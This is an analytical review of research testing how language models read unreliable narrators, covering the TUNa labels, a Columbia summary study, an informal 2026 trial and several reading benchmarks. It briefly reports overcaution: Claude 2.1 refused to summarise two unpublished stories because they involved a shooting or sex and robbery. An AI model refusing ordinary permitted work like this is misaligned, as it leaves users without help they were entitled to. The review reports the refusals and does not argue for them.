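The researchers asked the models to explain their wrong answers. These explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but they suggest some patterns. When looking for verbal tics, the models saw hedging and defensiveness where the annotators saw neither, and they missed digressions. Sometimes a model found a tic but judged it too slight to make the narrator unreliable. That is a sensible judgement, but TUNa's definition doesn't allow it.

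On the contradiction task, the models often predicted that another character disagreed with the narrator when none did. When classifying narrators by stock type, they tended to label a narrator a madman for describing strong feelings.

The researchers also compared results for different kinds of text, using Llama 3.3 70B to sort them. The models judged male narrators correctly more often than female ones. When a text had two or more characters, they were wrong more often than right on the contradiction and stock-type tasks. On the contradiction task, this may be because a narrator who is alone has nobody to contradict them, so "reliable" is usually the right answer.

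### What the labels measure

Many of TUNa's labels can apply to a narrator whose account needs no correcting. Hedging is the clearest problem. A witness who says "I think it was Tuesday" may be taking more care than one who says "It was Tuesday", and under Grice's maxim of quality, speakers should mark what they aren't sure of. TUNa includes the opening of Charlotte Perkins Gilman's *Herland*, whose narrator regrets having to write from memory because he has lost his carefully made notes and pictures. The annotators labelled him an unreliable narrator who hasn't changed, though nothing in the snippet is wrong and he seems unusually conscientious.

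TUNa labels some exaggerations as hedging. In one example, a student complains that his club's small request for money has annoyed the organisers of a lavish Halloween party. TUNa lists "spends a ton of money" and "super fancy" as hedging language.

The Reddit posts raise the number of tics in another way. People write to r/AmItheAsshole to ask whether they are at fault, and an admission of fault counts as a verbal tic. One man bought a badly patched-up truck and ran up road tolls while it was still registered to the seller. The annotators' evidence against him included the question "Am I the asshole?", which the forum exists to answer.

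The label for contradiction can apply to narrators who are probably right. A guest at a Chicago hotel complains of weak coffee, a hard mattress and slow laundry, and mentions that a friend recommended the place. The guest is labelled unreliable because the friend's opinion differs, but a reader has no reason to trust the friend, who may have stayed in a better room, over the guest.

The models were also given a different definition of contradiction from the one the researchers report for the annotators. It required the contradicted narrator to have already shown some unreliability in their own words, and the annotators' definition did not. A model could therefore lose marks by following its instructions.

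Shen objects to the category behind the stock types. She points out that readers find a narrator naive or mad by noticing something odd in what he says and judging it by what they know of the world and of the genre, not by comparing him with similar narrators in other books. A reader who had never met another fictional madman could still see that something is wrong with Gogol's clerk.

TUNa strengthens her objection, because some of its narrators fit a type without getting anything wrong. In one blog post, the writer learns that the family has decided to turn off a grandfather's life support, and wonders how the grandmother can bear to say goodbye. The annotators labelled the writer a madman because of the strong emotions. They labelled a hotel guest a pícaro for warning other travellers that the "free breakfast" was a cup of coffee and a biscuit or two. One annotator's note mentions "clever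 vibes". These labels describe a tone of voice, and Chatman's point that a narrator's character does not in itself make the narrator unreliable applies here too.

A model that called the grieving grandchild reliable would lose marks for an answer most readers would accept. The answer key therefore accounts for some of the low scores, though it is hard to say how much.

### Who and what the collection leaves out

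Brei and her colleagues excluded narrators who deliberately deceive and cited Booth in support, although he allowed that unreliable narrators could be liars. This removes narrators like Christie's Dr Sheppard, whose unreliability is least in doubt. The exclusion is also hard to apply to a snippet of about 150 words, where an annotator often can't tell whether the narrator is lying or mistaken.

No text in the collection is longer than 1,050 tokens. The blog posts, Reddit posts and reviews are complete, but the fiction comes in fragments, and the evidence against a narrator often appears far from the claim it undermines. Stevens gives his professional reason for visiting Miss Kenton early in *The Remains of the Day*, but most of the evidence against it comes later. A fragment from the first chapter would give a model little reason to doubt him except his manner. The researchers recommend testing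 longer texts, including whole stories and books.

TUNa also doesn't test whether a model can work out what really happened. A model could get every label right without identifying a single fact that a narrator had wrong or left out, and the rule against hypothetical details discouraged the annotators from looking for such facts. With a hotel review, nobody can check what really happened. The waiter from the hamburger story and his reliable double, for example, share a grievance and a digression about thirty years of waiting at tables. An annotator could reasonably find verbal tics in both, and they would then count as the same in the first task.

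Many of the snippets come from famous books, so a model may recognise Huck's voice and remember that critics call him naive. Judging by the scores, this didn't help much, perhaps because few critics use Hansen's categories.

The results are also old for this field. Five of the six large models date from 2024 and the sixth, o3-mini, from January 2025. Two of the six were small even for that time. The six models' scores on these labels are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

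### Annotating the reasons

The German literary scholar Janina Jacke has drawn distinctions that would suit a test better. Jacke (2018), in *Unreliability and Narrator Types*, separates five kinds of unreliability:

1. The narrator's claims about the facts of the story are false or importantly incomplete.
2. The narrator's beliefs about those facts are false or importantly incomplete.
3. The narrator's value statements conflict with a relevant set of values.
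4. The narrator's actual opinions about values conflict with it.
5. The narrator's actions conflict with it.

Separating claims from beliefs lets the labels account for narrators who lie. Dr Sheppard knows what happened in the study but leaves it out, so his claims are unreliable even though his beliefs are accurate. Huck's claim and his belief are both wrong when he reports that the widow grumbles over her food. Boffer Bings has few false beliefs about events but shows all three kinds of unreliability that concern values. The last kind is the most debatable, because it counts bad conduct as unreliability in itself.

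Jacke and the computational linguist Jonas Kuhn have also led CAUTION, a project on annotating unreliable narration, with funding from the German Research Foundation. The University of Stuttgart's *Computer-aided Analysis of Unreliability and Truth in Fiction* (2022) describes a plan in which groups of annotators work closely on eight German short stories from the nineteenth to the twenty-first century, and the researchers explore about 30 more stories and novels by computer and annotate parts of them.

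CAUTION's annotators mark signs of unreliability, as TUNa's did, but they also record the assumptions that make a sign a reason for doubt. The project's main example is Arthur Schnitzler's "Andreas Thameyers letzter Brief" (1902), in which a man writes a letter to prove that his wife has been faithful. She has given birth to a dark-skinned baby nine months after being alone with visitors from a distant country. A TUNa annotator would probably record a defensive tone. A CAUTION annotator would also have to state the main premise behind the doubt, that a child's skin colour comes from its parents.

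Jacke and Kuhn planned to write these chains of reasoning in a formal system of belief revision, the same family of logic that Maier and Semeijn use, so that a computer could check whether each conclusion follows. They expected that readers who suspect the same narrator would reason in similar ways. If so, annotators could choose from a catalogue of standard patterns instead of inventing a new analysis for every story.

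*Intelligent systems in research on literature*, an abstract about the project's methods, suggests using imperfect AI programs to test such a chain one step at a time. One program might look for exaggeration, the abstract's example of a sign in the narrator's style. A scholar could check its findings against the human annotations before relying on them in the next step.

Such annotations would let a researcher check a model's reasons as well as its verdict. A model that classified Thameyer as unreliable because he protests too much could score lower than one that mentioned the baby. But eight stories are far too few to measure the difference between two models, and each story takes much longer to annotate than the five minutes per text in TUNa.

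## Models tested on stories they had not seen

Unpublished stories remove the risk, present in TUNa, that a model recognises a famous book and repeats what critics have said about it. For *Reading Subtext* (2024), Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues at Columbia University recruited nine writers, eight of them with a degree in writing, who supplied 25 short stories that had never been online. In December 2023 and January 2024, the researchers had GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarise each story in about 400 words. These models are now several generations old.

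The researchers also checked that the stories were unfamiliar, using a measure called perplexity:

> perplexity = 1 / p

Here p is the geometric mean, over the whole text, of the probabilities a model gives to each word, or part of a word, that actually comes next. A small version of Llama 2 had a perplexity of 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which was in its training data. That makes p about 77 per cent, so the model could nearly recite the chapter. On the new stories its perplexity ranged from 9.2 to 21.6, which puts p between 11 and 5 per cent. The researchers could not measure perplexity for GPT-4 or Claude.

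### Authors as the answer key

Nobody had published an interpretation of these stories, so the researchers asked each writer to judge the summaries of their own work. A writer knows what happened in a story, including whatever the narrator hides or misunderstands. The writers needed five to ten minutes to judge a story's summaries, whereas the researchers took 60 to 90 minutes to read a story and review its summaries. The writers also confirmed which of their narrators were unreliable, so the researchers avoided the kind of dispute critics have had over Dr Primrose.

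On the rhetorical approach, the writer is the right person to ask what a story means. But a story doesn't always convey what its writer intended. In one story the narrator is on a mountain and remarks, "The cold settled into me." The writer meant that the narrator died there, and marked a summary as wrong for saying the narrator decided to stay at the summit. The writer is badly placed to judge whether the story gives a reader enough to work out the death. Currie would want to know what an informed reader could infer, but the study had no readers besides the writer.

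The writers seem to have accepted readings other than the ones they intended. One praised a summary for analysis "that even I—the writer—hadn't done".

Language models could not have replaced the writers as judges of the summaries. Claude gave full marks for accuracy to 85 per cent of the summaries, while the writers gave full marks to 27 per cent. Claude's accuracy ratings had almost no correlation with the writers' (r = 0.05), and GPT-4's had a weak one (r = 0.37).

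### What the summaries got wrong

The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 on whether it covered the plot, kept to the facts, read well and interpreted the story correctly. On keeping to the facts, 44 per cent of GPT-4's summaries earned a 4, against 30 per cent of Claude's and 8 per cent of Llama's. The researchers concluded that all three models made factual mistakes in more than half their summaries. This is a strict count because it treats any score below 4 as a mistake, and a 3 meant that the summary was mostly accurate but some details weren't clear. Seven of the writers later marked individual errors and found 16 errors of fact across all of GPT-4's summaries and 62 across Llama's. They also marked 18 interpretations by GPT-4 that the stories didn't support.

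Ten of the 25 stories had unreliable narrators. All three models did worse on them, going by the average of the four ratings:

| Model | 15 stories with reliable narrators | 10 stories with unreliable narrators | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.45 | 3.28 | −0.17 |
| Claude 2.1 | 3.29 | 2.89 | −0.40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.60 | 2.45 | −0.15 |

Subbiah and colleagues took this as evidence that unreliable narrators are a challenge for language models, but the evidence is weak. The researchers had also expected flashbacks and specialised subplots to make stories harder, yet GPT-4 scored 0.32 higher on stories with flashbacks, and Claude scored 0.38 higher on stories with specialised subplots. Since differences of that size can appear in the opposite direction from the one expected, much of the difference in the table may be due to chance. Four writers also supplied 20 of the 25 stories,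 so one writer who judged severely and often used unreliable narrators could have produced much of the gap. All three models did worse on stories with unreliable narrators, but they read the same stories and had the same judges, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate results would be.

The individual mistakes are more informative. One narrator describes himself as practical and says he wants a "small, normal life". He meets a girl, thinks she is "just like me", and adds that she loves travelling. GPT-4 wrote that the two of them share a desire for a simple life, because it believed both his description of himself and his claim that the girl was like him. The inference is valid, but the reader isn't supposed to trust the narrator, and the one concrete detail he gives about the girl suggests she doesn't want a small life.

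In another story, the narrator says that a character named Arkady "looked nice", and mentions feeling warm in the cheeks. The writer meant the reader to see an attraction that the narrator doesn't state. Claude missed it and described a more conventional romance. The researchers thought the models assumed too quickly that characters want what people usually want. Common sense helps readers when a narrator claims that a dead man's heart is beating, but it is a poor guide to a narrator who is shy about unusual feelings.

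The study had no human summaries of the same stories. People given 400 words might also leave out the blush.

### "The Distaff Texts"

An informal trial in 2026 used newer models and a much more devious narrator. The short story "The Distaff Texts", posted on an internet forum, consists of letters from an enslaved scholar to a free one. They live in a distant future where scholars argue about which old books are genuine and which were forged by a demon called Belial. The letter-writer constantly praises his master, agrees with him that women can't be educated, and apologises for straying from literary matters.

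The plot emerges from the letter-writer's digressions. He loves Phoebe, a courtesan whom the master discarded for a new purchase called Jessica. His correspondent sends him a method for purifying ink, which leaves him with a sweet-tasting residue that he promises to dispose of safely. Soon the master has gout, and Jessica keeps bringing him wine. The letter-writer mentions more than once that the master has no wife or heir. The correspondent's sister then becomes engaged to the master, and the slaves plan a wedding gift for a later anniversary, when nobody could annul the marriage. They are going to poison him, and his widow will inherit.

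Other facts are harder to infer. The letter-writer says he would never dare teach Phoebe to read, and that people who learn late can't read silently. In his next letter, he reports that he read his friend's reply aloud a second time and laughed in a lighter tenor than usual, which surely means Phoebe was reading it.

This narrator tells his friend false things but expects the friend to see through them, which makes him more like Pagis's official than like Stevens or Boffer Bings. By Heyd's definition, he is therefore reliable towards the friend and unreliable towards anyone who intercepts the letters. A reader of the story has to work out whether to read the letters as the friend would or as an interceptor would.

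One reader gave the story to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each set to reason at length, and asked them to analyse and summarise it in depth. The reader then compared the answers with their own interpretation:

| What the reader thought was going on | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slaves are poisoning the master | Caught | Caught | Caught, and named the poison as lead acetate |
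| The letter-writer's servility and contempt for women are a cover | Mostly missed | Mostly missed | Caught |
| Jessica is a child | Caught, with little evidence | Caught, with the evidence | Missed, and took her to be male |
| Julian, a reclusive scholar, is really his sister Elizabeth | Hinted at | Didn't mention Elizabeth | Caught |
| Belial's forgeries are writing by AI | Missed | Missed | Missed |

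All three models identified the murder, though the story never states it. If the reader was right that the story was too new to be in their training data, they could not have learned the answer from a study guide. The clues also point to a single answer much more clearly than those in "Suzanne Delage" do, so a correct answer here is better evidence of understanding.

The second row is the most relevant to the question of narrators. GPT-5.4 and Claude both recognised that the letter-writer's account needs correcting, but they corrected it in the wrong way. In GPT-5.4's reading, his love for Phoebe had weakened his loyalty without freeing him from his master's way of thinking. Claude's answer had a heading about what the narrator "Doesn't Realize He's Telling Us". Both treated him as a narrator like Stevens, who gives himself away without realising it, when he is closer to a spy writing in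 code. This is inconsistent with their own finding that he was plotting a murder by post. Unreliable narrators who don't understand their own stories are common in fiction and very common in criticism, so the models may have defaulted to that type.

The reader wondered why the models noticed the crime but missed the AI, which had seemed more obvious. In the story, Julian has servants type books into an ancient computer, which turns their words into numbers. It finds the same signature in nine books out of ten, and he concludes that those nine are Belial's. The reader suggested that training data contain many stories with half-hidden crimes but hardly any about the future of machine-written text, and that training a model to be harmless makes it slow to see AI as a source of harm. The reader had also found the story on a forum where people talk about AI all the time, which must have helped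 them notice the AI, but they didn't think this was the whole explanation.

The trial ran each model once on one story and used one person's interpretation as the answer key, which that reader acknowledged might be wrong. GPT-5.4 wrote that Elizabeth "may be far more than a mere conduit" for her brother, which the reader counted as a miss, but another marker might not have. The list also leaves out Phoebe's reading lesson, so a model that spotted it would have received no credit. The trial included no similar story with an honest letter-writer, so it can't show whether these models would also have found a conspiracy in innocent letters. Repeating it on later models would be weaker evidence, since the story and the discussion of it are now online.

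### Noticing and saying

Another reader replied that the models had most likely failed to notice what they left out, but wouldn't bet on it. This reader argued that models are cautious about taboo subjects, especially in the first answer of a conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 particularly so, which means they might have noticed more than they wrote. The reader would have bet, at favourable odds, that a longer conversation could get Gemini to mention the master's abuse of a child and Claude to say who Julian is, but nobody seems to have tried it.

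Taboo doesn't explain this case well. Claude, supposedly the most reluctant of the three to discuss taboo subjects, called the master "almost certainly a pedophile" and quoted the evidence. Gemini didn't avoid the subject either, since it suggested, wrongly, that Jessica might be a young boy in disguise. And there is nothing taboo about Elizabeth writing under her brother's name.

The simpler argument, that a summary can omit things the model understood, is harder to dismiss. Every summary leaves things out, and Claude may have omitted Elizabeth because she seemed too minor. In the Columbia study, Claude 2.1 refused to summarise two stories at all, one about a shooting and the other involving sex and robbery, and those refusals don't show whether it understood them.

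Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, provide some evidence on how much the request matters. They had language models write short allegories of 27 historical events, without naming the events or the people and places involved. Six models then interpreted the stories. The researchers told each one to act as a literary critic, a "deep reader" or a historian, and only the historian's instructions mentioned looking for historical connections. These are the shares of answers that identified the right event, for the strongest model from each company:

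| Model | Deep reader | Literary critic | Historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 45% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 26% | 63% |

GPT-5 could connect nearly all of the stories with the right event, but when asked for a deep reading it did so less than half the time. A small hint, an invented author's name from the right culture, raised its deep-reading score from 45 to 57 per cent. A researcher who had only asked for a deep reading would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

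These results don't show, though, whether GPT-5 recognised the event but left it out as not worth mentioning, or didn't look for one until told to. People often do the second. Sparks and Rapp's readers, for example, ignored what they knew about a speaker's honesty until a question called for it. The historian's instructions also give away part of the answer, since a model told to find a historical event only has to work out which one. Every story in the set was based on an event, so the test could not detect a model that finds historical events in stories without them. There was no human comparison.

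The stories may have been easy as well. Ahuja and colleagues say they weren't trying for very subtle writing. In the same work, they had models play a game in which a player scores by giving a clue that some, but not all, of the others understand. More than half of every model's clues were so obvious that everyone guessed correctly. Models will probably make the secrets in test stories just as obvious, which is a reason to prefer human writers.

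For "The Distaff Texts", a researcher could ask a model in a fresh conversation how old Jessica and Phoebe are and who writes Julian's letters. The researcher could then ask the same questions about a version of the story in which Julian opens his own front door.

### Familiar passages with changes

Models sometimes fail even when the question is direct. The LALA benchmark, published in October 2026, includes a question in which models must explain how rewriting Hamlet's soliloquy in the style of an AI chatbot affects the speech. As with unreliable narration, a reader of parody has to see that the author doesn't share the voice on the page. Foster and colleagues tested 17 models, and the human assessors gave every answer zero. When the researchers reworded the question, the automated judge gave zero to 168 of 170 answers. No model adequately explained how the rewriting changed the meaning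 and produced a parody.

The 17 models included Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much newer than those in the Columbia study. Human assessors gave these three 72, 64 and 60 per cent of the available marks on the whole benchmark, against an average of 40 per cent for all 17. The Hamlet question therefore shows a particular weakness, and a strange one for chatbots. Most writing about the soliloquy concerns Shakespeare's version, and the researchers observed that when a question had altered wording or a misleading premise, models often gave a familiar interpretation without checking it against the passage.

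Much of the models' trouble with literary questions in general came from leaving things out. An automated judge gave their answers 84 per cent of the marks for relevance but only 28 per cent for covering the points in the expert's answer. The answers also got just 37 per cent for accuracy, which suggests that the models were not simply leaving out points they knew. These averages include several small models and two trained only to predict text, so they understate what the leading models can do.

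### Model summaries and human ones

Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The novels are out of copyright and the models had probably trained on them, so the researchers supplied the full text for some summaries and only the title and author's name for others. Another model matched each sentence of each summary to the chapters it described.

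Models evidently summarise a novel less well from memory than from its text, even when the novel is published and has a Wikipedia page. Given only the title, the models left out 42 per cent of the chapters on average, and 23 per cent of their sentences matched no chapter. Some of those sentences were invented, especially by the smaller models. Given the text, the models left out 27 per cent of chapters, close to the 22 per cent left out of the human summaries, and only 5 to 7 per cent of their sentences matched no chapter.

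The models also gave more space to endings than the human summarisers did, and the difference was larger when the models had the full text. Averaged over a whole summary, the difference is slight. On a scale where 0 is the first chapter and 1 is the last, the average sentence by GPT-5.4 described a point at 0.57 and the average human sentence a point at 0.54, a gap of about one chapter in a novel of 32 chapters, the average length in the collection. But GPT-5.4's summaries had a visible spike in coverage at the very end, while the human summaries covered the story almost evenly.

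Christie saves Dr Sheppard's confession for the last chapters of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, so a summary that dwells on the ending will name him as the murderer even if the model would not have suspected him at the study door. The letter-writer of "The Distaff Texts" never confesses, and most of the evidence against him is in the middle. Summaries are therefore a better test on stories like this one, provided the model also has to explain the middle.

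Hicke and colleagues checked which chapters a summary covered, but not whether it repeated a narrator's claims as facts. Researchers could test this with the same pairs of summaries. For novels with unreliable narrators, they could mark whether each sentence containing a doubtful claim states it as fact or attributes it to the narrator, then compare the models' summaries with Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's editors would set a high standard, since several people can correct one summary over many years and all of them may know how the book ends.

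## Tests of the separate skills

To work out what happened to the waiter's hamburger, readers notice that two of his sentences conflict, keep his version apart from the facts, blame him rather than the author for the conflict, and conclude that the customer left hungry. Researchers have tested language models on most of these skills one at a time, usually with far more texts than the trials with whole stories used.

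### Judging what is true in a story

A theory of fictional truth can supply the correct answers for a test. *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models* (Pichler and Pagel, 2026) derives three principles from Lewis's analyses and uses true-or-false statements about two short German stories. In Arthur Schnitzler's "Amerika", a man steps off a ship in the New World and remembers a lost lover, Anna. "America" was their private name for a spot behind her ear. In Wolfgang Borchert's "Das Brot", a wife finds her husband in the kitchen at night, where he has secretly cut himself some bread, and he pretends he heard a noise.

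On the first principle, only what the story states, or what follows from it, is true in the story. The second adds what is true in the real world according to present knowledge. The third adds what people believed when the story came out. Some statements get different answers depending on the principle:

| Statement about "Amerika" | The story alone | With present knowledge | With beliefs of the time |
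|---|---|---|---|
| Anna was once the narrator's lover. | True | True | True |
| The narrator hated the smell of Anna's hair. | False | False | False |
| Science can determine Anna's smell precisely. | False | True | False |
| The emperor of Austria-Hungary is called Franz Joseph. | False | False | True |

"False" here includes anything the principle doesn't make true, so the key cannot mark a question as left open by the story.

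One researcher wrote the statements and the other labelled them. They kept only the statements they agreed on, 68 to 74 for each story and principle. Four models read each story in full and judged each statement. Google's Gemini Flash did best throughout, with F1 scores of 100, 92 and 91 on the three principles for Schnitzler and 99, 84 and 87 for Borchert. Always giving the more common answer would have scored between 38 and 44.

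Explaining the principle to the models usually lowered their scores. The average over the four models fell from 82 to 67 on Schnitzler and from 83 to 66 on Borchert. But the plain instructions didn't mention any principle, so a model given them couldn't know whether to count the emperor's name as true. It could score well on all three keys only if the keys agreed about most statements. The high scores with plain instructions therefore show mainly that models can tell what these two stories say and imply, which is easier than choosing between theories of fiction.

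Such a key would mark correct answers wrong if the narrator were unreliable, because all three principles take whatever the narrator states as true. A model that denied that foxes were learning to pick locks would lose a mark. The farmhand raised the same problem for Lewis. Pichler and Pagel also mention Currie's objection to relying on the real world. They had worked out the basis of the test with Janina Jacke, and a key based on her distinction between what a narrator claims and what is true in the story would be better.

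### Keeping a belief apart from a fact

If a man says "I believe the Atlantic is the biggest ocean", a model asked whether he believes it should answer yes, even though he is wrong about the ocean. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested models on such distinctions between belief, knowledge and fact. In 2025 they published the study as *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, with 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy on first-person beliefs was 98.2 per cent when the beliefs were true and 64.4 per cent when they were false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

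The models tended to correct the speaker instead of acknowledging the belief. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper (2025), models released since May 2024 were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the speaker said "I believe". When the question was about what "Mary believes", the drop was only 1.6 per cent for these models and 15.5 per cent for older ones.

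So the newer models could usually separate a belief from a fact, but did it badly when the mistaken person was the one talking to them. A narrator also says "I" but isn't the person asking about the story, so a model that knows it is reading a story should treat the waiter as it treats Mary. The right way to treat an anonymous first-person post like those in TUNa may be less clear, because the user could have written it.

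The models' mistake is also the opposite of being fooled by an unreliable narrator. They replaced the speaker's belief with the fact, whereas a reader fooled by the waiter takes his version as fact. And a model can know the size of the Atlantic from its training, but it can learn what happened to the hamburger only from the waiter.

### False-belief stories

False-belief tests are closer to fiction, since the model has to follow a character who has missed something. For a study published in 2024, Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief stories, so that models could not have memorised them. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman showed that a small change could defeat an earlier model, GPT-3.5. In the usual story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"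 and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that this changed what the character believed.

Later tests control the wording more strictly. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes 192 passages made from 12 templates. In each passage, two characters move an object in turn, and one of them either sees the other's move or misses it. Both places are mentioned twice, in varying order, so a model can't succeed by naming the place mentioned more often. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that models usually show some sensitivity to what a character believes but do worse than people, and that small changes to a story disrupt their performance.

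The strongest models have since passed at least one harder version. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), one character has a false belief about an object's colour, another knows the truth, and the model must say what the second thinks the first believes. The passage mentions both colours and the order of the clauses is random, so guessing is right half the time. Models trained only to continue text failed by naming the true colour, at every size tested up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Models also trained to follow instructions passed from about 7 billion parameters up, and the frontier models made no mistakes. The researchers warn that testing only one framing of the task can't show that the ability is robust.

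In all these stories, a trustworthy, impersonal narrator says where the object really is or what colour it has, and the model only has to keep that separate from what a character thinks. A reader of the waiter's story, however, gets the false version first and has to work out the true one from a detail about a bin.

A test can also make a biased model look perceptive. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* used stories about faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact. For example, a man might tell a colleague that only a fool would have hired the new manager, unaware that she did the hiring. In every one of the original stories the speaker didn't know, so a model that always attributed ignorance would score perfectly. LLaMA2-70B did get a perfect score, so the researchers wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's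 remark suggested ignorance, knowledge, or neither. Like the waiter's reliable double, the new versions can expose a model that always gives the same answer.

### Noticing contradictions

The waiter gives himself away by contradicting himself, but a contradiction may also be an author's mistake. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether models could find such mistakes, or plot holes. They based their definition on Lewis's idea of truth in a story:

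> isTrue(f, F \ {φₑ}) ⇒ isTrue(f, ¬φₑ)

Here F is the set of statements that are true in the story f, and φₑ is one of them. The statement φₑ is a continuity error if the others together imply that it is false. In the waiter example, this definition reveals a conflict but not which statement is wrong. The hamburger in the bin implies that the customer didn't eat it, and "He ate the whole hamburger" equally implies that it wasn't in the bin.

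The researchers made flawed stories by having models from the GPT-4 family edit old tales from Project Gutenberg. A model picked a fact established in the opening and rewrote the tale as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original opening to the rewritten remainder. At least three people checked each result, and 207 stories passed. Adding 207 unedited stories made a set of 414, with an average length of 731 words.

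Models had to say whether a story contained a plot hole and, if so, identify the sentences that conflicted. In the last column below, models receive full credit for correctly saying that a story has no plot hole.

| Reader | Right about whether there is a plot hole | Also right about where |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 58% |
| o1, low effort | 71% | 65% |
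| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% |
| Nine students of English | 76% | 68% |

The models did much worse on 200 fairy tales averaging about 2,700 words. The best, o1, correctly judged whether a tale had a plot hole 61 per cent of the time, and most scored close to chance. The students didn't attempt these longer tales, so it is unclear how much harder people would have found them. Longer reasoning rarely helped. o3-mini got worse at pointing to the error when its reasoning increased from under 1,000 tokens per story to over 5,000, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did improve.

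All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do far better on short tales, but novels remain difficult. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that as stories reach 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions a model lists grows far more slowly than the text, because it can't list them all. The researchers therefore placed a marker in the text and asked only for contradictions that come to light after it, with all the earlier text as evidence. The same method could test a model on Stevens, whose reasons for his journey and the evidence against them are many chapters apart.

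The kinds of mistake recorded in *Finding Flawed Fictions* are more relevant to unreliable narrators than the scores are. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often reported a plot hole when a character was bluffing or pretending to be nice. They also mistook magic in fairy tales for errors of logic. The students seldom made either mistake and mostly went wrong by overlooking details. In Yacobi's terms, the models blamed the author when they should have considered the character's motives or the rules of the story's world. A model with this habit could find the conflict in the waiter's story but attribute it to a careless writer.

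Plot-hole tests can't correct the habit of blaming the author, because that is the right answer whenever a test contains a real contradiction. *Lost in Stories* (2026) measures the consistency of long stories written by models. It uses a model to look for faults such as characters knowing things they never learned and important objects that are never mentioned again. Unexplained knowledge is a mistake in a badly planned story, but in a detective novel it probably means that the character is the murderer.

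Models can also create contradictions when they summarise. Ahuja and colleagues had several models summarise 200 fairy tales, then used their best detector to look for plot holes in the originals and the summaries. It flagged 31 per cent of the originals and 45 per cent of the summaries by the most consistent model. These figures are rough because the detector makes many mistakes, but some of the contradictions in the summaries are clear. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while still asleep.

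### Misleading questions and open readings

A question can contain a false claim, just as a story can. One question in the LALA benchmark wrongly assumes that "Excellent wretch!" in *Othello* expresses jealousy. Human assessors gave the 17 models' answers 10 marks out of a possible 34, or 29 per cent. Each answer could earn up to two marks, so at least seven models got none. Another question, which tells the model to demonstrate that the word "honest" in *Othello* comes to be unambiguous praise of the hero, also earned 29 per cent.

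Foster and colleagues found that the models averaged 25 per cent on 20 questions with misleading premises or altered wording, compared with 48 per cent on 39 questions of propositional logic. Excluding the two models trained only to predict text would raise the 25 per cent to about 28. Human assessors gave three leading models, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, full credit on 73 per cent of the individual skills marked in logic, but 53 per cent of those marked in textual interpretation.

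Low scores on the *Othello* questions may partly reflect gaps in knowledge, since a model has to remember that Othello suspects nothing yet when he makes the speech. The waiter's story needs no outside knowledge of that kind.

The models did even worse at keeping two readings open. On the ambiguous reply "Drop the lore man", they earned 4 marks out of 34, so at least 13 of the 17 got nothing, though a score on a single question is only a rough guide. DeepSeek R1's answer described an impatient listener who didn't want the backstory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer described a friendly listener who wanted all of it, and mentioned the other meaning but dismissed it. The average rose to 44 per cent when GPT-5.6 Sol marked answers to reworded versions of the question, but either the rewording or more generous marking could explain the rise.

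Pichler and Pagel tested something similar with 60 statements about each of their German stories. They allowed a third answer, "not fully articulated", for connections that a text leaves readers to supply, which the German theorist Wolfgang Iser called gaps. One such statement is that Anna left the narrator of "Amerika". The best F1 scores were 75 for Schnitzler and 78 for Borchert, lower than for any of the true-or-false tests. A third label makes a test harder, though, and always giving the most common answer would have scored only 18.

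A model that settles on one reading too early will do badly with *The Turn of the Screw*. But it may do well with the waiter's story, which has only one good explanation, so a test made up of such stories wouldn't expose the weakness.

### Finding the evidence

A reader who doubts a narrator should be able to point to the passage that justifies the doubt. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) gave models a whole novel and an extract from a critic's essay with a quotation removed, and asked them to find the missing quotation in the novel. The test used 292 extracts about seven novels.

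Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right passage 65 per cent of the time. One of the researchers, who has a degree in English and had read the novels, attempted 40 of the extracts and got 22 right (55 per cent). Gemini got 25 of the same 40 right (62.5 per cent). The researcher took about 12 minutes over each extract, and Gemini took 45 seconds.

In one extract, the critic calls Chillingworth, the villain of *The Scarlet Letter*, melodramatic. The human chose the passage where horror writhes across his face, because its violent verbs fit that description. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 all chose a calmer passage about his looks and his uneven shoulders. The critic's essay also supplies the interpretation, so the task is only to find evidence for it, whereas a reader of the waiter's story has to notice the bin before having any interpretation to support.

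### Inside the models

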